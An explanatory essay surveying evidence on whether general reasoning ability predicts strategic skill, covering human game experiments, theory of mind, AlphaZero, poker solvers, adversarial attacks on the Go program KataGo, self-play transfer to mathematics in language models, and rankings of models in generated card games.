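Four of the games were undercutting games. In one, both players pick a number from 1 to 7. A player wins $10 from the other by picking 4 when the other picks a higher number, or by picking exactly one less than the other's number when that number is 4 or lower. A level-0 player picks at random, so level 1 picks 4, level 2 picks 3 and level 3 picks 2.

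The other six were two-player guessing games in which the players had different ranges and targets. For example, Ann picks a number from 100 to 500 and earns more the closer she is to 0.7 times Bob's number. Bob picks from 300 to 900 and aims for 1.3 times Ann's number. At level 1, Ann expects Bob to pick the middle of his range, 600, so she picks 420. At level 2, she expects Bob to assume she will pick the middle of her range, 300, and therefore to pick 390, so she picks 273.

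The table shows how often a student had the same estimated level in two games, or in the two kinds of game taken as a whole.

| Comparison | Same level | Expected if levels were random |
|---|---|---|
| Two undercutting games | 57.6% | 26.3% |
| Two guessing games | 34.7% | 31.1% |
| All undercutting games with all guessing games | 27.3% | 29.4% |

A student's level in one undercutting game therefore predicted their level in another fairly well, but it didn't predict their level in the guessing games. If one student had a higher level than another in the undercutting games, the order was slightly more likely to reverse in the guessing games than to stay the same.

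The students also took five short tests: ten IQ questions, a memory test, a test of reading emotions from photographs of eyes, three puzzles with tempting wrong answers, and a bidding problem. Georganas and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.17 between the students' total scores and their expected earnings across the ten games, which could have arisen by chance. When they considered the tests separately, only the puzzles predicted earnings.

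Levels are a doubtful measure of skill, so this is weaker evidence against a general strategic ability than it looks. Only 14 per cent of choices in the guessing games exactly matched the prediction for any level above 0, so many students may not have been reasoning in levels at all. In an earlier experiment with such games, where participants first had to pass a test on best responses, the figure was 49 per cent. A higher level also isn't always better. Level-2 players earned the most because most of their opponents were at level 1. A skilled player should reason to different levels against different opponents.

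Expected earnings are a better measure, and their weak link with test scores is compatible with Gill and Prowse's results. High scorers in that study gained an advantage only after seeing how others played, and the Ohio students never saw how others played. A ten-question IQ test is also a crude way to compare 116 university students.

Closeness to equilibrium is just as unreliable a guide to skill. In the *centipede game*, two players take turns choosing whether to stop and take the larger share of a growing pot or to pass. Reasoning backwards from the last turn implies stopping at once. In one experiment, every chess grandmaster who moved first stopped immediately, but Gill and Prowse report that none did in a close replication by Levitt, List and Sadoff (2011). Passing is the better choice if opponents are likely to pass too, so the second set of grandmasters may have played at least as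 well as the first.

### Reading other people's minds

Psychologists call the ability to work out what others want, believe and intend *theory of mind*. In one standard test, people look at photographs of eyes and choose a word for each person's state of mind, such as "jealous" or "panicked". Bossaerts, Suzuki and O'Doherty (2019) consider this ability essential to penalty kicks in football, which are a form of matching pennies. The goalkeeper wants to dive towards the corner the kicker chooses, while the kicker wants the goalkeeper to dive the other way.

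Theory of mind may also help when people can't see each other's faces. In some markets, a few traders (insiders) have information about what an asset is worth. Their trades move the price, so others can learn from price changes if they can tell when insiders are trading. *Exploring the Nature of "Trader Intuition"* (Bruguier, Quartz and Bossaerts, 2010) found that people who were better at predicting price changes in such markets also scored higher on two tests of theory of mind.

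Clever people might do better on every test, so this correlation alone doesn't show that theory of mind adds anything to general intelligence. Corgnet, DeSantis and Porter used laboratory markets to separate three sources of success in *What Makes a Good Trader?* (2018). Fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about new problems, helps traders make statistical inferences. Cognitive reflection, the habit of checking one's first answer, helps them avoid biases. Theory of mind helps them judge how much information another trader's order contains. In the microscope auction, a buyer could be excellent at calculating the best bid but poor at working out why the rival had just raised theirs.

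Fé, Gill and Prowse (2022), in *Cognitive Skills, Strategic Sophistication, and Life Outcomes*, found a similar division among more than 700 children who played several strategic games. Cognitive ability and theory of mind both predicted how many steps ahead a child reasoned, but only theory of mind predicted whether a child responded to another player's intentions. Someone who responds to intentions might, for example, accept a small share from a player who could not have offered more but refuse it from one who could have.

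This is some of the best evidence that the two abilities can partly be measured separately, because a difference showed up on a test of theory of mind but not on a test of reasoning. It is less clear that the children who responded to intentions were more competent. They may have turned down money to punish meanness because they cared about fairness, and the children who took the money may have understood the other player's motives too.

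### Children and apes

In *Humans have evolved specialized skills of social cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues compared 105 German children aged two and a half with 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. All of them took the same 16 tasks over several days. The physical tasks included tracking a hidden reward, judging quantities and using a stick as a tool. The social tasks included copying a solution, following a person's gaze and working out what someone was trying to do.

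| Average share of correct answers | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |

Species accounted for about 14 per cent of the variation in physical scores and 72 per cent in social scores. Chimpanzees were better than the children at using the stick (74 per cent against 23), while the children were better at learning by watching (86 per cent against 10). Animals and children who were better at controlling their impulses did better on the physical tasks, but not on the social ones. According to Tomasello and Moll (2010), researchers looked for a general intelligence factor, which would make an individual's scores rise and fall together across tasks, but found none.

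Chimpanzees and small children can be about equally good at dealing with objects but differ greatly in social skill. However, Herrmann and colleagues' social tests mostly measured how well an individual learned from and communicated with a helpful human. A chimpanzee that fails to follow a pointing finger might still compete shrewdly for food.

Herrmann and colleagues also offer another interpretation of their results. The children beat the chimpanzees on three physical tasks that required understanding causes, such as inferring from a noise where a reward was hidden. Perhaps humans are unusually good at understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts. Science and mind-reading would then draw on the same ability, much as those who treat games as ordinary decision problems would expect.

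### From people to artificial agents

Correlations among people show which abilities tend to occur together in human brains. Human ancestors lived in groups, where understanding others would often have been useful. Robalino and Robson (2016), in *The Evolution of Strategic Sophistication*, argue that when new strategic situations keep arising, agents that learn what others want have a sharp advantage over those that don't, because they can apply that knowledge in the next unfamiliar game. The advantage remains even if the ability has a small drawback. Evolution could therefore have given nearly everyone some of this ability, whatever their score on a Raven test, whereas training only on proofs creates no pressure to learn what others want.

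The students in these experiments had also spent about two decades among other people. Their results show how much intelligence helps people who already have that experience, but don't imply that an AI trained only on mathematics would bargain well.

The way children develop may link scientific ability to social skill in humans, but an AI wouldn't need that link. Herrmann and colleagues think children's early social skills let them absorb the knowledge of their culture, including mathematics. A child who could not learn from others would probably never become a scientist. An AI can learn mathematics from text and automatic proof checking without being able to follow a teacher's gaze.

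Evidence that theory of mind and reasoning are separate abilities applies no better to language models. The two might depend on partly different mechanisms in a brain and still improve together in a language model, which learns both from human writing. The tests may also measure something different in a language model, since it could pass a theory-of-mind test in a different way from a child.

Gill and Prowse's finding about learning is perhaps the most likely to carry over to AI, because it doesn't obviously depend on a human brain. Their high scorers began no better than the rest and pulled ahead by using what they saw. An AI that is good at finding patterns could do the same if it can learn during the game and its opponents behave regularly enough for it to find a pattern within ten rounds.

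## Does training on games improve other reasoning, and the reverse?

Researchers can train an AI system on one kind of task, such as mathematics, and test it on another, such as bargaining, which they couldn't do with children because no child learns only mathematics. The oldest evidence comes from programs that learned only to play games.

### Programs that only play

DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by *self-play*, which means training a system by having it play against copies or earlier versions of itself. It started with only the rules. Its neural network takes in a position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Training repeats one cycle:

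1. The program plays a game against itself, choosing each move by Monte Carlo tree search guided by the network.
2. Because the search looks ahead, its choices are usually better than the network's first guesses.
3. The program adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the search's choices, and its estimates come closer to the actual result.
4. The better network makes the next search stronger.

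AlphaZero beat the strongest existing programs in all three games, though it needed a separately trained network for each.

Poker players, unlike chess and Go players, can't see the whole state of the game, and they have to decide how often to bluff. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built their poker program Libratus around *counterfactual regret minimisation* (CFR), a 2007 method that minimises regret separately in every situation a player could face.

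Kuhn poker, a toy game with three cards, is small enough to show how CFR works. Each player puts in one chip and gets a jack, a queen or a king. A player may bet one more chip, and the other must then call (match the bet) or fold (give up). The higher card wins if nobody folds.

1. The program lists every situation in which a player must act, described by what that player can see. In one of them, the second player holds the queen and the first player has bet.
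2. It starts by giving every action the same probability.
3. It works out what each action would earn on average against the current policy. Folding the queen loses 1 chip. The first player is still betting at random, so is equally likely to hold the jack or the king. Calling therefore wins 2 chips half of the time and loses 2 the other half, for an average of zero.
4. It subtracts what the current mix earns, which is −0.5. The regret is +0.5 for calling and −0.5 for folding.
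5. It multiplies these regrets by the probability that the deal and the opponent's choices lead to this situation, as if the player had been trying to reach it (hence "counterfactual"), and adds them to running totals.
6. In the next round, it plays each action in proportion to its total regret, ignoring negative totals. If no total is positive, it plays all actions equally often.

The second player now always calls with the queen. This makes bluffing with the jack unprofitable, so the first player bluffs less, which makes calling with the queen less attractive. The policies keep shifting, but in a two-player zero-sum game their average over all rounds approaches a Nash equilibrium. At the equilibrium in Kuhn poker, the second player calls with the queen one time in three. A first player who bets holds the king three times as often as the jack, so calling with the queen loses 1 chip on average,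 the same as folding.

Full-size poker has far too many situations to list, so Libratus solved a simplified version in advance, then worked out the current hand in finer detail as it played. In 2017 it beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands. Two years later, Brown and Sandholm's Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker, where an equilibrium policy no longer guarantees that a player will at least break even on average.

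Meta's Cicero (2022) comes closest to a negotiator. It plays Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players bargain in private and then all move at once. A planning program used the board and the conversation to predict the other players' moves and choose Cicero's moves. A language model then wrote messages to fit the plan. In 40 online games, Cicero ranked in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game. It could not have learned this from self-play alone, because copies of one program tend to settle on conventions that people don't share. Its designers therefore made the planner try to win while staying close to how humans play.

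These systems are skilled at games but lack general ability, and studying them can't show whether practice at games improves other reasoning. AlphaZero's network accepts only board positions, so researchers could not test it on mathematics even if self-play had taught it something useful there.

### Beating a champion by playing badly

Even within one game, a program's skill can be very uneven. KataGo, a Go program trained much like AlphaZero, is far stronger than any human under normal conditions. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents solely to beat it.

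Their adversary trained against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving on to stronger ones as it improved. It learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, so it had an excellent model of its opponent.

The first adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search, by getting it to pass too early. Wang and colleagues patched KataGo against this attack and trained a new adversary, which got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning typically stayed above 99 per cent until shortly before the capture, often until the move before. The new adversary won all 1,048 games against the patched program without search, and 95.7 per cent when KataGo examined about 4,000 positions per move, which is enough to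 make it much stronger than the best humans. Against the unpatched program, the adversary won 72 per cent of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move.

Yet the adversary loses to human amateurs, even though it beats a program that beats professionals. One member of the team, a Go expert, learned the adversary's strategy from the game records and won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online without computer help.

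The attempts at repair have had mixed results. In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting a small share of its self-play games from positions where the trick was under way. The resulting program almost always beat the original adversary, but after further training the adversary won 47 per cent of games against it, again with about 4,000 positions per move. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

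- **More practice against the trick.** A newly trained adversary still won 56 per cent of games against KataGo's May 2024 version, which examined about 65,000 positions per move. Another found a completely different trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason.
- **An arms race.** Over nine rounds, the researchers trained a defender against the latest adversary, then a new adversary against the defender. The last adversary won 42 per cent of games against the last defender at the same depth of search. A separate adversary, trained with less than 5 per cent of the defender's computing power, won 81 per cent when the defender searched about 500 positions. According to the project's page *Iterated adversarial training*, this fell to 4 per cent at about 4,000.
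- **A different kind of network.** The researchers trained a Go program on a transformer, the design that language models use, and it fell for the ring as well.

*Adversarial policies in Go* reports the same weakness in programs by other developers, including Leela Zero and FineArt. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only against its own style may never see the positions it misjudges.

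KataGo has continued to train since May 2024, so these win rates may not hold for current versions. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top player, beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026, but The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that he had a two-stone head start in each game and won the deciding game with calm, territorial play. The match tested KataGo's ordinary strength, so it is little evidence of how KataGo would do against an opponent trained to find its blind spots.

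Go players can explain the ring to a novice, who then knows how to avoid it. KataGo needed many examples and still lost to variations that look much the same to a human. This is some reason to think general ability would help in games, since a system that could understand the explanation might be much harder to beat the same way again.

### From self-play to mathematics

Language models can both play poker and take a mathematics test, so researchers can use them to test whether training on one kind of task improves performance on the other. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, trained five small models by self-play on three zero-sum games: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation in which two players trade wood and gold that they value differently. Each model played both sides and wrote out its reasoning before each move. It received a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss,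 and saw no mathematics problems during this training.

Whoever moves first in tic-tac-toe tends to win, so the researchers compared each result with the average for that game and side. Without this correction, the models eventually stopped writing out their reasoning, and their mathematics score fell from 35 to 12 per cent.

The researchers then gave the models eight tests, six in mathematics and two in science and general knowledge. For comparison, they trained other copies to imitate 25,000 games that a larger model had won. The table shows average scores in per cent.

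| Model | Before training | After imitating expert games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Most of the first model's gain didn't require three games. Training on Kuhn poker alone raised it to 43.4.

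Liu and colleagues think the models learned habits of reasoning that also work in mathematics. A player who holds the jack and faces a bet can compare two cases, folding and losing 1 chip or calling and losing 2. A student solving an equation with an unknown whole number can likewise try zero, then one, then two. The researchers used another language model, GPT-4.1, to look for such habits in 290 games and about 47,000 mathematics solutions. Late in training, case-by-case analysis appeared in 72 per cent of the games and 71 per cent of the solutions. Calculating expected values appeared in 78 per cent of the games but only 28 per cent of the solutions. The habits became more common as the mathematics scores rose, which fits the explanation but doesn't prove it.

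*Play to Generalize* (2025) found a similar effect in a model that handles images as well as text. Training on simple visual games raised the model's mathematics scores without harming its general visual ability, whereas other models trained on mathematics often lost some of that ability.

Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Stratagem*, got a smaller gain when they ran SPIRAL's published code on Qwen3-4B-Base as a baseline for their own method. The average on the same eight tests rose from about 33 to 37.5, a gain of 4.4 points instead of 10.5. Half of the gain came from one mathematics test, while the score on another fell from 50 to 45. Some of the tests have only a few dozen questions, so individual changes are noisy. Feng and colleagues had an interest in showing that their own method was better, but the comparison still suggests that the size of the gain is uncertain.

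### Better reasoning or better test-taking?

A model can score higher without reasoning better, for example by learning to put its answer where the grader looks for it or to finish before it reaches the length limit. Qwen3-4B-Base and the other base models had learned mainly to predict text, so they had plenty of room to improve in this way, and they gained the most. Llama, which had already learned to follow instructions, gained 2 points, and the DeepSeek model, which had already trained on reasoning problems, gained 1.4.

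The training also gave the model practice with the test format. In Feng and colleagues' version, the prompts for both games and mathematics include instructions to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box.

Liu and colleagues' results against Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, show how much the base model had to learn just to take part. The table gives win rates in per cent.

| Player | Tic-tac-toe | Kuhn poker | Negotiation |
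|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 24.5 | 31.3 | 8.2 |
| Base model | 17.5 | 21.5 | 15.6 |
| Base model after self-play on all three | 54.3 | 53.9 | 33.2 |

In two of the games, the base model did worse than random play. It also won only 0.2 per cent of its games of Pig Dice, which depends heavily on luck, but 99.8 per cent after self-play on the other three games. Better reasoning could not explain so large a gain in a dice game, so the base model was probably failing to make valid moves.

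One of Liu and colleagues' experiments makes it less likely that learning the format explains all of the gain in reasoning. They trained one copy of the model against itself and another against a fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. The second copy practised the same format, and its win rate rose from 0 to 62.5 per cent, but its reasoning scores improved less than those of the self-play copy. If the model had only needed to learn the format, both kinds of training should have helped about equally. A third copy, trained against random moves, broke down, so it can't show what stable practice with the format alone would achieve.

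*Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) also suggests that training on games teaches models more than format. The models learned from records of game searches that ranked the possible moves by value. Qwen3-4B-Base's win rate on unfamiliar games rose from 15 to 45 per cent, and its average on six mathematics tests rose from 24.1 to 36.6. The results varied between models, and neither making legal moves nor writing longer reasoning was enough by itself to produce the gains.

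The length limit on answers also matters. In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a small model on 100 single-player games, such as mazes and arcade games, another on 100 mathematics problems and a third on 100 programming problems. They then tested the three copies and the original model on 3,100 reasoning puzzles. The original model solved 56.0 per cent, the programming copy 59.0, the mathematics copy 62.3 and the games copy 63.5. Training on games thus seemed to help more than training on mathematics when the models could write long answers, but the mathematics copy did better under tighter limits.

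The share of the model's answers that hit the length limit fell from 22.6 per cent before training to 6.5 per cent after game training. Some of the 7.5-point gain may therefore have come from finishing more answers, although training on mathematics and programming also reduced the number cut off. On competition mathematics, where the length limit was twice as high, the model's score stayed at about 78 per cent, and its results on programming tests didn't clearly change either. Each copy of the model came from a single training run, so small differences between copies may be due to chance.

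### Do the other players matter?

Training on Creus Castanyer and colleagues' games improved reasoning about as much as training on mathematics did, even though the games contain no opponent whose choices matter the way a negotiator's do. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) found that a model trained on puzzles, with no mathematics after its initial training on text, could solve more hard mathematics problems when allowed many attempts. The model had learned to plan, check its work and backtrack. Further training by reward made it better at carrying out calculations but less inclined to abandon a failing approach.

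The skills that carry over from poker to algebra may therefore have little to do with other players. Comparing cases and calculating expected values are part of planning, which an excellent mathematician should be good at anyway. A model that learned to guess when a particular opponent was bluffing would not obviously get better at algebra.

Liu and colleagues did find that self-play worked better than training against a fixed opponent, so a changing opponent may help. Their explanation is that a model can exploit a fixed opponent's habits, while an improving copy of itself keeps giving it harder problems. If so, the opponent mainly supplies exercises at the right level, which a good teacher or a well-ordered set of mathematics problems could also provide.

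Some skills seem to carry over from one kind of interaction to another. *MARSHAL* (2025) trained models by self-play on cooperative and competitive games, and the models then did better in systems of several AI agents. But this is transfer from one multi-agent skill to another, and even that doesn't always happen. When Liu and colleagues trained a model on negotiation alone, its win rate at Kuhn poker against Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 21.5 to 16.8 per cent.

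### From mathematics to games

Whether a strong scientist could be weak in games depends more on the reverse direction, ideally tested against unfamiliar opponents that adapt.

Liu and colleagues' data provide a rough substitute for such a test. They tested a version of the same small model that had ordinary instruction training but no self-play. Across six games, it won 57.6 per cent of the time against Gemini 2.0 Flash, almost as often as the model trained by self-play on three of those games (59.5 per cent). In the negotiation game, it won 46.2 per cent of the time, compared with 33.2 per cent for the three-game model and 39.1 per cent for a model trained only on negotiation.

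This is good evidence that broad training can produce game skill without special practice, at least in simple games against one fixed opponent. It can't show that mathematics was responsible, because ordinary training of this kind mixes many tasks, including conversation, and some of the advantage must have come from knowing how to follow the rules.

*Reasoning Like an Economist* (2025) reports a narrower test, in which training a 7-billion-parameter model on economics problems raised its score on such problems by 14.7 percentage points. The model also reached a Nash equilibrium more often than before when it played copies of itself in unfamiliar games. But economics is largely about incentives, so this training was much closer to game theory than training on algebra would be. Playing the equilibrium more often also doesn't necessarily lead to higher payoffs.

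According to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), it is still "actively debated" how far reinforcement learning on one subject carries over to others. The paper reports training two models on 48,000 mathematics problems and testing them on programming, knowledge and planning. Gains on tests like these would give some evidence about a model's ability to plan in a game, but little about its ability to predict an opponent.

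### What transfer can and cannot establish

If training a model on games improves its mathematics, games and mathematics must share some skills or habits. Training a model to prove theorems would then probably make it somewhat better at games too. Keeping it bad at games would take extra effort and might weaken its mathematics, because it would be hard to stop the model from comparing cases in poker without also stopping it from doing so in algebra.

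The gains in these experiments are averages, and an average can rise while a particular weakness remains. The Go program KataGo improved for years without learning to judge ring-shaped groups of stones correctly. Training on mathematics could likewise improve a model's planning but leave it unable to tell when a negotiator is bluffing. The model would then win more games overall but still lose to opponents who found this weakness.

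Transfer from mathematics to games would mean different things depending on the opponents. If mathematical training improved a model's results in tic-tac-toe, that would show only that the model plans better. Better results against an unfamiliar opponent who changes tactics halfway through would suggest that the training also helps with opponent modelling.

A failure to transfer could be more informative than a success. If a model improved greatly at mathematics while its results against adapting opponents stayed the same, this would be a case of training one ability without the other, provided the model was making valid moves and still had room to improve. Such a result from a small model might not hold for the much larger ones that now prove theorems. Every language model in these experiments had also learned from human writing first, so none started without some knowledge of how people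 bargain.

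## Do language models' game results follow their general ability?

If general ability leads to multi-agent competence, the language models that do best at other work should also do best in games. Researchers can check this by ranking many trained models on both. The comparison can include the large models people use, which are far more capable than those in most of the training experiments. It can't show what made a model good at games, but it might reveal a generally capable model that is conspicuously bad at them.

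Chess and poker are imperfect tests because models' training data contains so much about them. In *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) therefore wrote a program that generates new card games and had twelve models play them against each other.

### Card games that no model has seen

The program assembles two-player zero-sum betting games from ready-made parts. It chooses the deck, hand size and betting rounds, and adds extras such as auctions, card swaps and peeks at the opponent's cards. Each part comes with text that the program uses to write the rulebook. Random players then test the game, and the program rejects it if, for example, one seat wins more than 65 per cent of the decided deals. Of 12,351 candidates, 2,000 passed, and the researchers picked 50 that differed from each other as much as possible.

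One of the 50 games uses only the tens, jacks, queens and kings of two suits. Each player starts with ten chips, pays three into the pot and gets three cards. Between betting rounds, players draw another card and may pay to peek at one of the opponent's cards. A hand scores the sum of its cards, with 11 for a jack, 12 for a queen and 13 for a king, but every king subtracts 3 points and a pair of jacks adds 3. A king is therefore worth no more than a ten, and someone who played by poker habits would overvalue it. For example, two jacks and a ten beat two queens and a king by 35 to 34.

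The researchers measured five kinds of complexity in each game, using simple simulated players instead of language models:

- *State space* is the number of different situations a player can face.
- *Temporal contingency* is how far the comparison between actions depends on unseen cards and on what happens later in the deal.
- *Opponent dependence* is how far that comparison changes with who the opponent is.
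- *Private information* is how much a player gains by taking its own cards into account.
- *Precision* is how much a small departure from the best action costs.

Nine models played in April and May 2026, and three newer ones joined in September, for a total of 40,412 matches. Each pair of models played every deal twice, swapping seats, so that neither benefited from better cards. The models had no information about their opponents' identities and no memory of earlier deals.

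A model's rating estimates how well it does against the other models. The difference between two ratings is the expected margin, which is the chips one model gains minus the chips the other gains. A model that takes three chips from its opponent therefore has a margin of six. For example, GPT-6 Astra's rating is 3.28 above that of Llama 3.3 70B, and its average margin when the two met was 3.20.

The table lists these ratings beside scores from LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer. It omits Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had a rating of +0.16 but did not take part in the later comparisons.

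| Model | Card-game rating | Rank | LMArena score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | +0.72 | 1 | 1474 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.64 | 2 | 1475 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +0.63 | 3 | 1497 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.63 | 4 | 1487 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.45 | 5 | 1472 | 6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | +0.45 | 6 | 1502 | 1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.05 | 7 | 1452 | 7 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | −0.14 | 8 | 1417 | 10 |
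| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −0.47 | 9 | 1433 | 9 |
| Qwen 3.5 | −0.55 | 10 | 1441 | 8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −2.56 | 11 | 1318 | 11 |

The order of the top four is uncertain. The September models (GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Fable 5.1) each played only three to five opponents, so their ratings are less precise than the others.

### How closely the two rankings agree

A *rank correlation* measures how similar two orderings are. It is 1 if they are the same, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. To calculate it, take the difference d between each model's two ranks, square the differences and add them up. For n models, the correlation is

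ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Claude Fable 5.1's ranks differ by five, so it adds 25 to the sum, and GPT-6 Astra adds 16. The total for the 11 models is 56, which gives a correlation of 0.75. About ten models are enough to detect a strong link but not to measure it precisely. Two unrelated orderings of ten models would reach a correlation of 0.56 about one time in twenty.

Most of the agreement comes from the gap between strong and weak models. Without Llama, which is last on both lists, the correlation falls to 0.66. Among the six best card players it is −0.37, so the models that users liked more tended to play slightly worse. That negative correlation means little, because the six are close together on both lists. Their LMArena scores differ by at most 30 points, and even with a 30-point gap, users would choose the higher-ranked model only about 54 per cent of the time. A model's LMArena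 score is therefore a good guide to whether it plays well or badly, but not to which of the best models plays best.

### Six new games

GPT-6 Astra does better at cards than its LMArena rank suggests, and Claude Fable 5.1 does worse. If these differences came only from luck or skill at betting games, they should disappear in other games. Shadarevian and colleagues therefore built six more games: three card games without the usual betting, a board game in which players can't see the whole board, a market, and a contract negotiation.

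Ten of the models played all six games. Their card-game ratings tracked their order in each game, with correlations of 0.66 to 0.88. For the six games combined, the correlation was 0.95, compared with 0.72 for LMArena.

A *partial correlation* measures whether two rankings still agree after allowing for what each has in common with a third. Here it asks whether the models that beat their LMArena rank in the original card games also beat it in the new games. Let x be the ranking in the original games, y the ranking in the new ones and z the LMArena ranking, and let r be the correlation between a pair of them. The partial correlation is

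(r_xy − r_xz × r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

For these ten models, both game rankings have a correlation of 0.72 with LMArena, so the result is (0.95 − 0.72²) / (1 − 0.72²), or 0.90.

The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.34 to 1.00. With ten models, a partial correlation can show that the third ranking doesn't explain everything, but one or two unusual models can account for much of the result. GPT-6 Astra came first in both sets of games and fifth on LMArena, while Claude Fable 5.1 came first on LMArena and fifth in both sets. Without those two models, the partial correlation falls to about 0.69.

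The researchers had planned this test when all ten models had finished only three of the new games. For those three, the partial correlation was 0.98, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.00. They calculated the figure for all six games afterwards, but it is probably the better guide because it covers a wider range of games.

Other checks make it unlikely that the models were just recalling poker. The researchers' advance predictions of the models' order matched the actual order at 0.96 on ten more games from the same program, and at 0.83 on ten generated card games without betting. Once the researchers allowed for a game's complexity, its distance from two standard research versions of poker made no difference to how well it reproduced the overall ranking.

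### Does LMArena measure problem-solving?

These results show that a model's skill in one game carries over to others, and that LMArena scores don't fully explain this. Problem-solving ability might still fully explain it if LMArena measures that ability poorly.

User votes are a doubtful measure of general ability, because few users can check a difficult proof and their votes also depend on tone, layout and speed. *AI 大模型周榜* (IT之家, 2026), a weekly report from a Chinese technology site, warns that the rankings reflect users' preferences and not absolute ability. Rankings for different tasks also disagree. In the week of 9–15 November, Claude Fable 5.1 was seventh for both text and building web pages, while GPT-6 Astra was outside the top ten for text but fifth for web pages. *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三* (杨, 2026) reports that three versions of Google's Gemini 4 led the text list a week later.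 One of them, Gemini 4 Argon, was only eleventh on a ranking of models as agents, which Claude Fable 5.2 led.

The settings may also differ. Shadarevian and colleagues ran Claude Fable 5.1 at "high" effort, whereas the score of 1502 in IT之家's list is for "max" effort.

A partial correlation that controls for an imperfect measure of general ability does not remove all of that ability's influence. GPT-6 Astra may play better than its LMArena rank suggests because it reasons better than users can tell, rather than because it has a separate talent for games. Testing this would require repeating the calculation with mathematics and science scores held fixed, which Shadarevian and colleagues did not do.

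### Comparisons with mathematics and science

*LMGAME-BENCH* (2025) compares eight models' ranks in several video games with their ranks on 20 other tests, including mathematics, physics, programming and language. Results in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, correlated closely with results in mathematics and programming. Results in *Ace Attorney*, a courtroom story in which the player looks for contradictions in testimony, correlated with results in language.

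But these games have no other player whose choices matter. Sokoban is a planning problem, so its link with mathematics is between two kinds of general problem-solving.

The statistics are also weak. *LMGAME-BENCH* fitted a formula that predicts Sokoban ranks from scores in language, physics, vision, mathematics and programming, and its predictions correlated with the actual ranks at 0.93. The formula has six adjustable numbers and only eight models to fit, so it could hardly have done badly. Even so, the same kind of formula reached only 0.25 for the number puzzle *2048* and 0.30 for *Super Mario Bros.*

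Some models did badly because they couldn't read the screen. Models that could process images played no better than random in 40 per cent of their runs. With aids such as a text description of the screen and a memory of past moves, 87 per cent of runs beat random play.

The researchers also trained a small model on Sokoban. Its score on one kind of block-stacking puzzle rose from 17.9 to 32.7 per cent. Its score on school mathematics problems stayed at about 89 per cent, which left little room to improve. It had plenty of room to improve on a programming test, but its score fell from 25 to 17.5.

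In *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games*, Verma, Huang and colleagues (2025) offer better evidence about games with an opponent. They had OpenAI's o1 model write the rules and code for two-player games, and kept 126 that worked. They then trained a program for each game by self-play and had language models play against it. GPT-4o and three other ordinary models won less than 10 per cent of their games. Three *reasoning models*, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, won 31 to 36 per cent.

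The difference is large, and invalid moves don't explain it, since they caused only a small share of GPT-4o's failures. So training for reasoning seems to go with much better play in unfamiliar games. But the models also differed in other ways, and the most successful, o1, had written the games. Better play against a fixed program may also come entirely from better planning.

### One skill or several?

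If game skill is general, a model that is good at one game should be good at most others. Shadarevian and colleagues estimated how much of the variation in results across their 50 games came from some models being better overall, and how much from models being unusually good or bad at particular games. After they removed random noise, overall strength accounted for about three quarters of the variation. When they excluded Llama, which was far behind in almost every game, that share fell to about 60 per cent.

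*Factor analysis* is a method for finding a small number of hidden quantities, called factors, that could produce the patterns in a large table of scores. For example, if children who do well in arithmetic also tend to do well in spelling and drawing, a single factor might account for much of the difference between children's scores in all three. With about ten models, the method can detect one strong shared pattern but may easily miss weaker ones.

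The researchers first subtracted each model's average, so the analysis covered only how its results varied from game to game. One factor explained 38 per cent of the remaining variation, more than chance would be likely to produce. A second explained 16 per cent, no more than they would expect from noise.

The first factor identifies games in which strong models pull further ahead of weak ones. These were mostly games with high temporal contingency, where a player has to think through many ways the deal could unfold. The best and worst models were 1.8 chips apart in the third of games with the least temporal contingency and 5.0 apart in the third with the most. The hardest games have larger stakes, which exaggerates this difference, but the gap still widened somewhat after the researchers adjusted for that.

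When several models faced exactly the same situation, those of similar overall strength made the same decision more often than others did, while models from the same company did not. This is what one would expect if play depended mainly on a general ability to reason through the deal, and less on each company's training.

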